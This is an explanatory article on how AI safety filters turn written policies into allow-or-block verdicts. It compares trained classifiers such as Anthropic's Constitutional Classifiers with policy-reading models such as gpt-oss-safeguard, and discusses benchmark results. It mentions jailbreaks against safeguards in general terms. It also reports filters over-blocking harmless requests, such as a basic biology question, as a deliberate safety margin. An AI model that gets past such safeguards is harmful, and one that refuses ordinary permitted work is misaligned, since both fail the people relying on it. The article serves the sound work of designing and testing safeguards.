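# Testing and revising AI safety filters written in plain language

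## What is a runtime safety filter, and what does it mean to specify one in plain language?

A runtime safety filter is a component outside an AI model that checks the model's inputs or outputs while people are using it. The filter can block the content, reroute it to another model or flag it. The models are mostly large language models, which write text in reply to a request and power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers and companies also call the filter a guardrail, guard, safety classifier or safeguard. *guardscope* (2026), a study of the controls around AI agents, uses "guardrails" for components that screen a model's inputs and outputs against content and safety policies. *LPG* (2026) describes the usual guardrail as a lightweight classifier, meaning a small program that sorts content into categories such as "safe" and "unsafe".

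A filter's rules usually start as a policy text, a document in which someone at the company describes in ordinary language what the filter should allow and what it should block. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, calls this document a constitution when using it to generate training examples for a classifier. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of a rule that allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

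### Where the filter sits

An input filter checks the request before the main model answers it. An output filter checks the answer, either once it is complete or while the model is still writing. Checking during writing matters because chatbots show their text as they produce it, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the full paper behind Anthropic's announcement, describes a system with an input classifier and an output classifier that runs while the model writes. After each token, the output classifier estimates how likely the whole answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the system stops the answer.

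"Input" covers more than what the user types. In Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released in 2026, the checks also cover stored memory, files, web search results and content from connected services, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. A paragraph deep in an attached document can therefore trigger a block.

Developers also train the main model to refuse certain requests. This is a different safeguard from a filter, although the user may see a similar refusal from either. A trained refusal is the main model's own behaviour, with no second component involved, and testers can tell the two apart by switching the filter off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of the model against jailbreaks, which are inputs that get prohibited help past a model's safeguards, with the production safeguards removed, and notes that the scores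 therefore measure only one layer of protection. In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude with and without filters on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. Claude alone refused 14% of them, and Claude with filters refused over 95%. The prompts included many of the attacks that worked best at the time, so the 14% doesn't show how often Claude refused ordinary harmful requests.

### What happens after a flag

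A filter produces a verdict, and what to do about the verdict is a separate choice. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a classifier that works on exactly this footing. It takes two inputs, a written policy and a piece of content, and returns a conclusion along with its reasoning. The developer then decides how to use the conclusion, if at all. (How a classifier gets from the policy to the conclusion is the subject of the next section.)

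The bluntest response is to block the answer, either before it starts or partway through. A milder one is fallback, where the system sends the flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. When this happens in Fable 5, the user sees a notice, and a label shows which model wrote the answer. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case Anthropic pauses the conversation and lets them edit the message or send it to a weaker model themselves. Fallback makes sense when the model's capability is more of a concern than the topic. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives that reason for rerouting biology requests to Claude Opus 5, which cannot help a malicious user as much.

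A company can also warn the user. Anthropic warns people when it believes their prompts break its usage policy, according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. For business customers who connect their own software to Claude, the warnings depend on how much violating content comes from the whole account.

A person can also review the case. OpenAI monitors its internal use of Astra with a system that pages staff, who can stop the work in progress. For outside users, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a monitor that checks for unauthorised actions by the model and may pause a task to ask the user to review the next step. Users can also request human review afterwards. For example, people whose accounts Anthropic has banned can appeal to its safeguards team.

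The consequences of a mistake depend on how the filter responds. A student whose harmless question triggers a fallback gets a somewhat weaker answer, but an engineer whose agent is stopped after running for hours may lose the task. OpenAI warns that its checks will sometimes stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

### Prose and exact conditions

A specification describes what a system must do, and people use it to judge whether the system works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* gives the example of a phone app. The customers want to be rid of annoying calls from call centres. The specification is more definite: keep a list of call-centre numbers, update it every so many days, compare each incoming number with the list, block the call if the number matches, and let all other calls ring.

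That specification is in English, but it leaves almost nothing to interpret, because a number is either on the list or it isn't. A programmer could easily turn it into a formal specification, a set of conditions that a program can evaluate exactly. "Block annoying calls" is an informal specification, prose that someone must interpret anew for each call. The two specifications differ partly in language, but more in how much judgment it takes to apply them.

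Traffic law has both fairly precise rules, such as speed limits, and vague ones, such as the rule against careless driving. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language*, lawmakers keep the vague rule because no single measurable criterion can capture every form of bad driving. People who write filter policies face a similar problem, because harmful requests also take too many forms to list.

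In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) work out what exact enforcement of a policy would require. They model a policy as a set of forbidden outputs, and a guard as a program that blocks or passes each output. The guard is "sound" if it blocks everything in the set, "permissive" if it passes everything outside it, and "exact" if it does both. A guard can be sound simply by blocking every output, or permissive by passing every output, but it is hard to be both. They prove that, for a language model able to produce any text, an exact guard exists only if some algorithm can decide whether a given output belongs to the set. A list of banned phrasings meets that condition, but idealised rules about whether a statement is true or what a piece of code does when it runs do not.

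The theorem does not set a minimum average error rate, so a filter for such a rule may still be right nearly all the time. Policies written in prose also face a problem before the theorem can apply, because the proof starts from a definite set of forbidden outputs, and a word like "dangerous" does not define one until somebody specifies what it covers.

### A policy for a chemistry tutor

Suppose a school runs a chatbot that tutors teenagers in chemistry, and a teacher writes the policy text for its filter:

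1. Allow explanations of high-school chemistry, including the properties of household chemicals.
2. Block instructions for making or purifying a dangerous substance. Exception: experiments from the school's own course.
3. Block help with acquiring restricted chemicals.
4. Allow advice that helps someone avoid or treat an accident.

These rules are made up, but their categories resemble a real example from Sharma and colleagues, which permits high-school chemistry and prohibits acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. They consider the list of permitted content essential because it keeps a filter from refusing too much.

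A student asks why salt dissolves in water. Rule 1 covers the question and no other rule applies, so the filter should let it through.

The next student writes, "We made hydrogen from water with a battery in class. How can I do it again at home?" It is unclear whether hydrogen counts as a dangerous substance. It burns and can explode when mixed with air, but it is also common in school laboratories. "Dangerous" is what philosophers call vague, because it has clear cases at both ends and no line between them. The exception doesn't settle the question either. Read literally, it allows the instructions, because the experiment comes from the school's course. But if the exception was made because a teacher is nearby during the course, it doesn't cover repeating the experiment at home.

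Courts disagree over wording in the same way. In *Garner v Burr*, an English case reported in 1951 and discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the law made it an offence to use a "vehicle" without pneumatic tyres on a road. Lawrence Burr had put iron wheels on a chicken coop and pulled it behind a tractor. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because they did not think a chicken coop was a vehicle. The appeal court held that it was one for the purposes of the Act, which aimed partly to protect road surfaces. Nobody disputed the facts or the wording of the statute.

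The hydrogen question also brings two of the teacher's rules into conflict. Rule 1 allows an explanation of how electricity splits water, but a good explanation names the equipment and the steps, which also makes it a set of instructions under Rule 2. If hydrogen counts as dangerous and the exception does not apply, Rule 1 requires the filter to allow the answer and Rule 2 requires it to block the answer, and the teacher has not ranked them. Legal systems often rank their rules. In the United States, for example, federal law overrides conflicting state law. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* that published principles for training AI models often lack such a ranking. One of their examples is a principle favouring the response most helpful to the user, which frequently conflicts with principles about safety.

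To measure how much interpreters disagree, the same researchers adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's published principles for Claude and had five openly available language models judge whether responses in real conversations complied with each rule. On 20 of the rules, at least one of the five models disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. This figure is a poor estimate of how often a concrete rule's verdicts would vary between models, because a single dissenter counts as disagreement and some of the rules are much more abstract than anything in the tutor's policy (one requires a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit"). But it shows that a verdict can depend on which model interprets the rule, as well as on the rule's wording. On average, all five models tended to read the rules broadly, but for a few rules, most of them favored narrow readings.

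He and his colleagues trace ambiguity both to how a rule is written and to how it is applied to a new case. The teacher could remove some of the ambiguity in the wording by replacing "dangerous" with a list of substances. The exception's ambiguity comes more from its application. It looked clear enough until a student wanted to repeat the experiment at home.

A student then asks about something the teacher never thought of: "My grandfather left a shelf of old darkroom bottles. How do I get rid of them?" No rule mentions disposal. Rule 3 covers acquiring chemicals, which this student already has. Rule 4 comes closest, if carelessly pouring them down the drain counts as an accident to avoid. The policy has a gap here and no default for gaps. A blocklist names what to refuse and allows everything else, while an allowlist names what to permit and refuses everything else. The teacher wrote some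 rules of each kind and never chose a default, so the filter will return a verdict that nobody decided on.

### False blocks and false allows

When the policy text settles a case, the filter can make two kinds of error. A false block stops content that the policy permits, and a false allow lets through content that the policy prohibits. Engineers also call these false positives and false negatives, where "positive" means that the filter flagged the content.

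| | The policy permits the content | The policy prohibits the content |
|---|---|---|
| **The filter lets it through** | Correct allow: a student learns why salt dissolves | **False allow**: a student gets help with buying a restricted chemical |
| **The filter stops it** | **False block**: a student asks why salt dissolves and gets a refusal | Correct block: the filter stops the help with buying a restricted chemical |

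In the vocabulary of Amer and colleagues, a sound guard has no false allows and a permissive guard has no false blocks.

Real cases do not always fit neatly into one cell. *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that when its writer asked Claude Fable 5 "What is protein?" in June 2026, the system switched to a weaker model. The same question got a normal answer soon afterwards. Anthropic had deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, because harmless and harmful biology can be hard to tell apart. For example, scientists who develop a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. The company calls the harmless content that it blocks out of caution a safety margin. If the rules in force covered nearly all of biology, blocking the protein question was correct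 under those rules and wrong only when judged by their purpose. Anthropic judges by the purpose, since it counts harmless requests inside the margin as false positives. In August it announced that it had rewritten the constitution with detailed exemptions for benign uses.

The column headings of the table come from the policy text, and the policy text may be wrong. The philosopher Raymond Turner, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that a description becomes a specification when it is "given correctness jurisdiction over an artefact". If the system and the specification disagree, the system has to change. Turner adds that this is an idealisation, since people also revise a specification when they find that it misses what they wanted. Better enforcement does not correct a specification of that kind. The call-blocking app may match every number perfectly and still refuse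 a call centre that is ringing back about a broken boiler. Amer and colleagues make the same point more generally, noting that even exact enforcement does not establish that a policy adequately captures safety.

Suppose the tutor's filter stops the hydrogen question. The filter may have misapplied the exception, in which case the school should fix the filter, or it may have applied the exception as written, in which case the teacher should fix the sentence. A tester who only compares verdicts with the policy text cannot tell which happened, because the text supports both readings. Someone has to ask the teacher what the exception was for. Even that may not help with the darkroom bottles, since the teacher had no view about disposal when writing the rules and will have to form one now.

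## How does a written policy become a decision to allow or block?

Suppose the teacher decides that the exception was meant for the classroom, so the tutor shouldn't explain course experiments to a student who wants to do them at home. The filter now has to apply that decision to every message. Developers have two main ways to make a filter follow a written policy. They can use the policy to generate examples and train a classifier on them, or they can give the policy to a language model along with each message it checks.

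Earlier filters came with a policy built in. Llama Guard, first released in 2023, is a language model that Meta fine-tuned (trained further for one task) to sort content into a fixed set of harm categories. According to *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark that compares such models, Google's ShieldGemma has four categories: sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment. A developer who needs a different category has to retrain the model, and the same is true of the classifiers behind OpenAI's Moderation API. To train one of these classifiers, people collect thousands of examples and label them under a written policy. The classifier learns from the labels and, according to OpenAI, is never given the policy itself.

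### Training a classifier on the policy

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers also learn from labelled examples, but a language model writes most of them. The process starts with a constitution that has a harmful half and a harmless half. In the one Anthropic published for chemical weapons, the harmful half covers acquiring, producing, formulating and weaponising the chemicals on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The harmless half lists dozens of topics, including the chemistry of baking and high-school laboratory procedures. It also lists crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as making a fake ID. These count as harmless here only because this classifier covers just chemical weapons, and other safeguards deal with fake IDs.

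Anthropic gives the constitution to a model that it has trained to be helpful but not trained to refuse. The model writes requests across all the categories, then harmful and harmless answers to each request. Another model removes accidental refusals, because a refusal labeled as a harmful answer would train the classifier to treat refusals as harmful. For the tutor's Rule 3, this step would produce invented conversations in which students ask where to buy restricted chemicals, and some of them get an answer.

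Next, software augments the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, while keeping their meaning and labels. Anthropic then adds harmless queries from contractors, so that the training data also includes the kind of thing people usually ask.

Anthropic trains two classifiers on this material. For the chemical-weapons version, it started from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than the one the classifier protects, and used a copy that had not yet been trained to avoid harm. Copies with that training did worse. Anthropic suspects that the training leads them to apply a different definition of harm from the constitution's. For instance, they might treat all talk of explosives as harmful, when the constitution covers only explosives for chemical weapons.

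The input classifier receives the whole request inside a prompt template, which describes the task and asks for a verdict. The template contains rules that aren't in the constitution, such as an instruction to flag any conversation too garbled to understand. An engineer who wants to know why the filter blocked something therefore needs the whole filter version, which is everything that determines the verdicts: the policy text, classifier model, template, threshold and settings.

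The output classifier sees only the answer, and it has to learn to judge an answer that isn't finished yet. Take an answer of T tokens with a label y, which is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. After t tokens the classifier gives p(t), its estimate of the probability that y will turn out to be 1. Training penalises every one of the T estimates for its distance from y, so the classifier learns to recognise a harmful answer from its opening. Since a single score over the threshold stops the answer for good, the number that matters in use is the highest score so far, m(t). Anthropic therefore trains on a mixture of the two:

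(1 − ω) · p(t) + ω · m(t)

The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training. Using m(t) from the start can make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token then gets corrected.

A score leads to a decision to allow or block only after someone sets a threshold. Anthropic tried many combinations of input and output thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within certain limits on false blocks. Under one limit, the rate of false blocks could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. That limit isn't in the constitution, but it helps determine how strictly the filter enforces every rule.

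The limits on false blocks also make the list of permitted topics important. A classifier that confuses baking chemistry with weapons chemistry needs a lenient threshold to stay within those limits, and a lenient threshold lets more harmful content through. Adding examples generated from the list improved the classifiers' robustness to jailbreaks by over 40%. Outside attackers found the finished classifiers hard but not impossible to get past, and in 2026 Anthropic described a two-stage successor.

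### Reading the policy at every check

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, is a pair of language models, 120b and 20b, that anyone can download. OpenAI built them with an approach it had developed for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. To train that tool, OpenAI gave a model content to label under written policies and rewarded it when its judgments matched those of human experts. This training teaches the model how to apply a policy, and the model receives the specific policy later, with each check.

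A developer puts the policy in the system message, which holds the operator's instructions, and the content to be checked in the user message. The content can be a request, an answer or a whole chat. The model writes out its reasoning in one channel, then gives its verdict in another. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* offers several formats for the verdict, from a single digit to a record with the rule number and a short rationale. The developer can also set how much the model reasons before it answers. For the hydrogen question, the reasoning might be that the experiment comes from the course, but the exception applies only in class and this student is at home. The verdict would then be "1, Rule 2".

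The guide recommends a policy in four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't violate the policy, and short examples near the boundary. It tells writers to avoid words like "generally", to state which rule takes priority when rules conflict, and to send unclear cases to a person. The tutor's policy, which doesn't define "dangerous" or rank its rules, would meet almost none of these recommendations. The guide's sample policy draws a fine boundary, allowing users to ask where to buy a common medicine but not where to buy it for a dangerous challenge.

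OpenAI's early testing suggests that policies of 400 to 600 tokens work best, although the model can handle about 10,000. Large platforms' policies are often much longer. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted about 3,000 words in the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky and more than 26,000 in Meta's. A company can split a long policy into several short ones, but according to the guide, each additional policy slightly reduces accuracy. Cutting detail has drawbacks too. When Majumdar and colleagues gave general-purpose models Bluesky's detailed rules in addition to its bare category descriptions, the models flagged roughly half as many posts and came closer to human judgments. The best length probably depends on the model, and OpenAI advises developers to experiment.

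Writing a usable policy is hard even for a company that has already written down its rules. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) had language models extract security rules from the design documents of two business applications. The best model found 53% of the rules that security engineers had identified for a human-resources application and 19% for a security-operations one. After engineers had reviewed the resulting prompts, GPT-4o used them to classify small test sets and got 68% to 73% right. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) also says that even experienced teams struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules. OpenAI responded by publishing ready-made policies that developers can adapt and use with gpt-oss-safeguard.

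### How accurate is a model that reads the policy?

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports three tests. In the first, each model received several policies at once, and its answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference label under every policy. The other two tests use F1, a score that combines precision (the share of flagged items that are violations) with recall (the share of violations that the filter flags).

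| Model | Correct on all policies | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The larger model could score 46.3% and still get most individual verdicts right. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, but if there were ten and the errors were independent, a model that was right 93% of the time on each policy would get all ten right only 48% of the time. Requiring every label to be right also exaggerates the differences between models. Under the same assumptions, the 14-point gap between gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the ordinary gpt-oss-120b would come to about three points per policy.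 Still, a developer who wants one model to enforce ten policies in a single check should expect at least one wrong label on a substantial share of difficult content.

The F1 scores are also difficult to interpret because most public benchmarks don't disclose the guidelines their labellers followed, a problem noted in *CoPE* (2025), which presents another policy-reading model. For ToxicChat, a set of queries to a public chatbot, OpenAI wrote a short prompt based on its own policies, so some of the apparent errors may be correct applications of those policies to queries the labellers judged by different criteria.

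OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and it suggests training a dedicated classifier for more complex risks. General-purpose models can also do better. *SafePro* (2026), a test of AI agents in professional work, gave gpt-oss-safeguard-20b a custom policy for spotting unsafe instructions. The safeguard model beat Qwen3Guard, which has fixed categories, by a large margin, but the much larger models that run the agents were far more accurate when prompted to act as judges.

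Several newer models are designed to keep the flexibility without the long reasoning. CoPE's model, with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), answers with a single token, 0 or 1. *Shieldstral* (2026) presents a model with 3 billion parameters that also answers in one token. It scores 91.3% F1 on a test of adapting to new policies, compared with 94.1% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard, also from 2026, accepts user-defined categories and explains its verdicts.

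Majumdar and colleagues gave Shieldstral Bluesky's policy and a random sample of Bluesky posts. It flagged 34% of the posts, while human annotators considered only 2.7% unsafe. The general-purpose Mistral model it derives from flagged about 10%. Shieldstral may do better on chatbot conversations, which such filters usually check and which differ from Bluesky posts, many of which include images. But a high score on a developer's own test of adaptability doesn't guarantee sensible decisions under somebody else's policy.

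### Changing one sentence

The teacher now rewrites the exception in Rule 2 as "Exception: experiments from the school's own course, if the student is doing them in class." For simplicity, we assume the school has also decided that hydrogen counts as dangerous.

If the school trained its filter on the policy, it first has to correct the old examples. Some of them show a student getting help with a course experiment at home, under the label "harmless", and if these stay in, the classifiers will learn the old rule along with the new one. The school has to remove or relabel them and generate new pairs, such as one student splitting water in class and another doing it in the kitchen. It then has to augment the new examples and check its pool of ordinary questions for similar cases, since real students also ask about experiments at home. Finally, it has to retrain the classifiers and choose the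 thresholds again, because the new scores may not line up with the old ones.

Even then, an output classifier that receives only the answer may not be able to apply the new rule, because instructions for splitting water can look the same whether the student is in class or at home. The rule depends on a fact that appears in the request, so the input classifier has to enforce it. The school could instead build an output classifier that also receives the request, but that would mean redesigning the filter for one clause.

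With gpt-oss-safeguard, the teacher edits the sentence and the next check uses the new text. The model can read the whole chat, including the student's remark about being at home. The teacher should still go through the rest of the policy, because an old example that allows a home experiment would now contradict the rule. The school may also have to retrain a classifier. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select the content that Safety Reasoner should review in areas such as biology. If the school copies this arrangement and its small classifier doesn't flag questions about kitchen experiments, the model will never apply the new sentence to them.

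A more basic worry is that the model may be given the new policy and still return the old verdict. *LPG* tested this on three models (gpt-oss-safeguard was not among them) by taking content that violated a policy, deleting only the rule it violated and running the check again. The verdict should have changed to "safe" every time. It did so in 64% of cases for Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, and in 82% when that model reasoned first, but in only 36% for DynaGuard-8B, a model made specifically for reading policies. *LPG* attributes such failures partly to what the models had already learned to treat as harmful, the same problem that led Anthropic to start from a model without safety training. Deleting a whole rule is a cruder change than adding a condition to an exception, so these figures don't predict how the teacher's edit would fare, but they are a good reason to test it. *SingGuard*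 (2026), which introduces another policy-reading filter, includes a test that adds and deletes rules and checks whether the verdict on the same content changes as it should.

Giving a new policy to a filter that already has its own categories works even less well. On the random Bluesky posts, Majumdar and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.14 for Llama Guard 4 with its own categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy in the prompt. Llama 4, the general-purpose model that Llama Guard 4 is built on, scored 0.44 with the same policy.

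### Cost, consistency and audit

A filter that reads the policy directly is much faster to revise than a trained classifier. OpenAI says Safety Reasoner lets it update a policy in production faster than it could retrain a classifier. The company often launches a new model with stricter policies, then adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. Anthropic's pipeline is slower but still much faster than collecting examples by hand, and Anthropic has used it to fix weaknesses as it found them.

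A trained classifier takes a lot of work to prepare but fairly little computing to run. Anthropic estimated that its pair of classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the guarded model. A reasoning model skips that preparation but generates written reasoning for every check. In some launches, OpenAI has used up to 16% of its total computing power for safety reasoning. These percentages are measured against different totals, so they don't show which method is cheaper for the same traffic.

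Reasoning also takes time. Anthropic's output classifier can stop an answer mid-sentence, whereas OpenAI sometimes shows the user an answer while Safety Reasoner is still checking it, and steps in afterwards if necessary. *LPG* proposes a model that compresses its reasoning into ten internal steps instead of writing it out, and runs about 11 times faster than a reasoning model of the same size.

Direct comparisons of accuracy are rare. Anthropic compared its trained classifiers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model prompted to do the same job. The trained classifiers stopped more jailbreaks, caused the smallest rise in refusals and cost the least to run. This favours training, but the basic prompt described the forbidden content in a few paragraphs and left out the full constitution. The comparison also dates from January 2025, before the release of models trained specifically to apply policies,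 such as gpt-oss-safeguard.

Majumdar and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 3.5 performed about equally well when given Bluesky's written policy (an F1 score of 0.60) and when given a set of Bluesky's past decisions (0.59). The random sample contained only about 27 unsafe posts, too few for a difference of 0.01 to be meaningful. The researchers also put the past decisions in the prompt and did not train a model on them, so the result does not establish that a written policy works as well as training on past decisions. Classifying posts was much slower with the examples, many of which included images. The open model Gemma 4 processed about 49 posts a minute with the written policy and about 10 with the examples.

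When a policy is in the prompt, the order of its rules can affect the verdict, even if, as with the tutor's four rules, the order has no bearing on what they mean. *LPG* reports that when lists of rules were shuffled, the four models tested gave consistent verdicts between 66% and 89% of the time. Shuffling lowered DynaGuard-8B's accuracy from 82% to 74%. Reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's consistency from 80% to 89%. A trained classifier like Anthropic's largely avoids this problem because it has no list of rules to shuffle at run time, though retraining it can change verdicts that have nothing to do with the edit.

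Easier auditing looks like the strongest reason to use a model that reads the policy. If the tutor refuses the hydrogen question, gpt-oss-safeguard can output an explanation that cites Rule 2 and the fact that the student is at home. A trained classifier returns a number, so the teacher would have to search the constitution and the generated examples for a likely cause. But the explanation may be wrong. OpenAI warns that the model's written reasoning can contain made-up content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy it was supposed to apply.

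Citations are still useful, particularly in large numbers. Majumdar and colleagues asked Gemma 4 and another open model, Qwen 3.5, to cite the parts of Bluesky's policy that supported their verdicts on posts the platform had already moderated. Gemma 4 left half of the 177 rules uncited. Many of those rules may not have applied to any of the posts, but a policy writer would want to check. When the two models' verdicts differed on whether a post was rude or safe, Gemma 4 tended to cite the definition of rudeness and Qwen 3.5 the exceptions to it, so the writer can see which two passages to reconcile.

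## Does the filter do what its policy says?

Suppose the school gives the teacher's four rules to a policy-reading model and gets sensible verdicts on the first few questions. The model may have applied the rules, or it may have relied on what it already learned about chemistry and teenagers, which agrees with the teacher most of the time. Nobody can tell which until the teacher changes a rule or writes one the model wouldn't expect.

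Researchers have tested filters and similar models in three ways that help show whether a filter follows its policy. They ask a model to name every rule that a conversation breaks. They delete or edit a rule and check that the verdict changes. They also reword a policy without changing its meaning and check that the verdict stays the same.

### Naming every broken rule

For *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) used language models to write 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, on subjects such as privacy, fraud and academic integrity. Each conversation comes with three policies, one for each level of difficulty. The 3,000 policies contain 61,699 distinct rules. The model under test reads a conversation and one of its policies, and has to list, by number, every rule the chatbot broke.

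At the first level, a policy has about 16 rules that a reader can apply one by one. Roughly half are distractors, which concern the same topic but never apply. The second level adds exceptions and conditions, bringing the average to about 29 rules. The third level has 33 rules on average, written in the vocabulary of an invented regulatory framework so that a model can't rely on what it knows about real ones.

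In one conversation, a start-up founder wants to store voice recordings from a smart-home device without asking for consent each time. The chatbot helps, with many disclaimers. At the first level, this breaks Rule 3, which forbids giving a database layout to someone who wants to avoid consent checks. At the second level, Rule 20 waives Rule 3 if the user says a boss is pushing for the plan, as this user does. The chatbot may then provide the layout, but it must warn that the boss's claim needs independent legal verification.

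Other additions make the policy stricter. Rule 7 requires the chatbot to recommend a professional whenever it provides code, and the chatbot did so. But under Rule 24, if the user faces a tight deadline, the chatbot must also warn about penalties for using the code before sorting out consent. It didn't, so Rule 7 now counts as broken. The correct answer contains six rules at the first level and seven at the second, with only three in both.

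Zhang and colleagues counted how often each model named exactly the right set:

| Model | Single rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.0% | 30.2% | 13.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
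| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

This test is much stricter than asking for a safe or unsafe verdict. The average conversation breaks between five and seven rules, depending on the level. A filter that found five of six violations would get no credit here, even though it would still block the conversation and pass a safe/unsafe test. The scores therefore don't mean that GPT-5.5 would wrongly allow or block half of these conversations. They matter more for a policy like the tutor's, where a typical question breaks one rule or none, so a single misreading can change the verdict.

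Exact matching also lowers scores on long policies. If a model's errors were independent, GPT-5.5's scores would correspond to about 96% accuracy per rule at both of the first two levels, and 94% at the third. So most of its drop from 54.0% to 35.3% could come from having nearly twice as many rules to get right. The number of rules would not fully explain the drop for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whose implied accuracy per rule falls from about 94% to 87% once the policy contains exceptions and conditions.

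When Zhang and colleagues gave that model one rule at a time, with the parts of the policy that bear on that rule, its exact matches at the second level rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. Apparently the model can apply a rule along with its exception, but mismatches rules and exceptions in a long list. A developer could check each rule separately, but that means many more checks per message, and someone has to work out in advance which rules belong together.

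When judging single rules, models often matched a keyword without checking who had said what. GPT-5.5 sometimes blamed the chatbot for a claim that the chatbot had attributed to somebody else or had denied. When judging exceptions, models commonly applied one because a single phrase seemed to fit, even though the rest of the conversation ruled it out. The tutor's hydrogen question could easily lead a model to make this mistake, because the student mentions having done the experiment "in class", which sounds like the teacher's exception, but wants to repeat it at home.

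More reasoning helps with the harder policies. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 at low and very high reasoning effort, on a looser score that credits near misses. The extra effort added 5.5 points at the second level and 14.5 at the third, but made little difference at the first. On a smaller sample, Claude Opus 4.7 named the exact set in 41.1% of second-level cases when it ran inside Claude Code, which lets a model work through a task in steps, and in 33.3% without it. A filter that has to check every message before the user sees an answer can rarely do that much work.

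These scores are hard to judge because Zhang and colleagues did not measure how well people do. The answer key itself comes from three language models, which voted on whether each rule was broken. Human experts agreed with the result on over 90% of the samples they reviewed. If the key were wrong on 1% of rules, even a perfect reader would match it on only about 85% of first-level policies and 72% of third-level ones.

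Some of the answers are also debatable. The key counts Rule 20 as broken in the smart-home conversation, even though the chatbot told the founder that "authority claims like that need verification". Presumably the remark was too vague because it didn't mention lawyers, but a careful person could decide otherwise. Majumdar and colleagues had the same difficulty with Bluesky's policy. When two models disagreed about a post, annotators judged which had made the better decision, and their agreement was only 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

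The scores in the table leave out cases that a model refused to judge, which were 7.9% of all cases for GPT-5.5. A live filter would still need a verdict on those cases. The test dates from June 2026, so the best current models may score higher.

### Deleting or editing a rule

A model could correctly name many broken rules just by having a good general sense of what chatbots shouldn't do. The deletion test in *LPG* is designed to rule this out by removing only the rule that the content violates, so the verdict should change to "safe". DynaGuard-8B, the only one of the three models built for reading policies, did worst, changing its verdict in just 36% of cases.

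*LPG* also reports that when the whole policy was missing, accuracy fell by 12 to 20 points and the models called nearly everything safe. So DynaGuard-8B does use the policy to some extent. But when only the relevant rule is missing, it still flags most of the content. It seems to need a list of rules before it will block anything, but which rules are in the list seems to matter little.

*LPG* concludes that specialised training has reduced an ability that ordinary models keep, but one specialised model is weak evidence for that. A high score on the deletion test also doesn't prove that a filter is good, because a filter that never blocks anything would return "safe" after every deletion. Without reasoning, Qwen3-4B was poor at finding violations, with an F1 score of 26.9% under the full policy, compared with 56.6% for DynaGuard-8B. With reasoning, it scored 55.1% and also did best on the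 deletion test.

The test also works only if whatever the policy doesn't forbid is allowed. This is true of a blocklist, but the teacher never chose a default. If the school deleted Rule 3 and then asked the filter about a student who wants to buy a restricted chemical, the policy wouldn't cover the question, just as it doesn't cover the darkroom bottles. The teacher would have to choose a default before the test had a right answer.

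A model may ignore a missing rule because it has learned to judge content by its appearance. According to *SingGuard*, filters trained on fixed categories often learn this shortcut, so putting a new policy in the prompt doesn't reliably change their judgment. *SingGuard* addresses this by training on the same content under several versions of a policy and working out the correct label again for each version. Some edits to the policy change the label and others don't, so the model can't just memorise a label for each piece of content.

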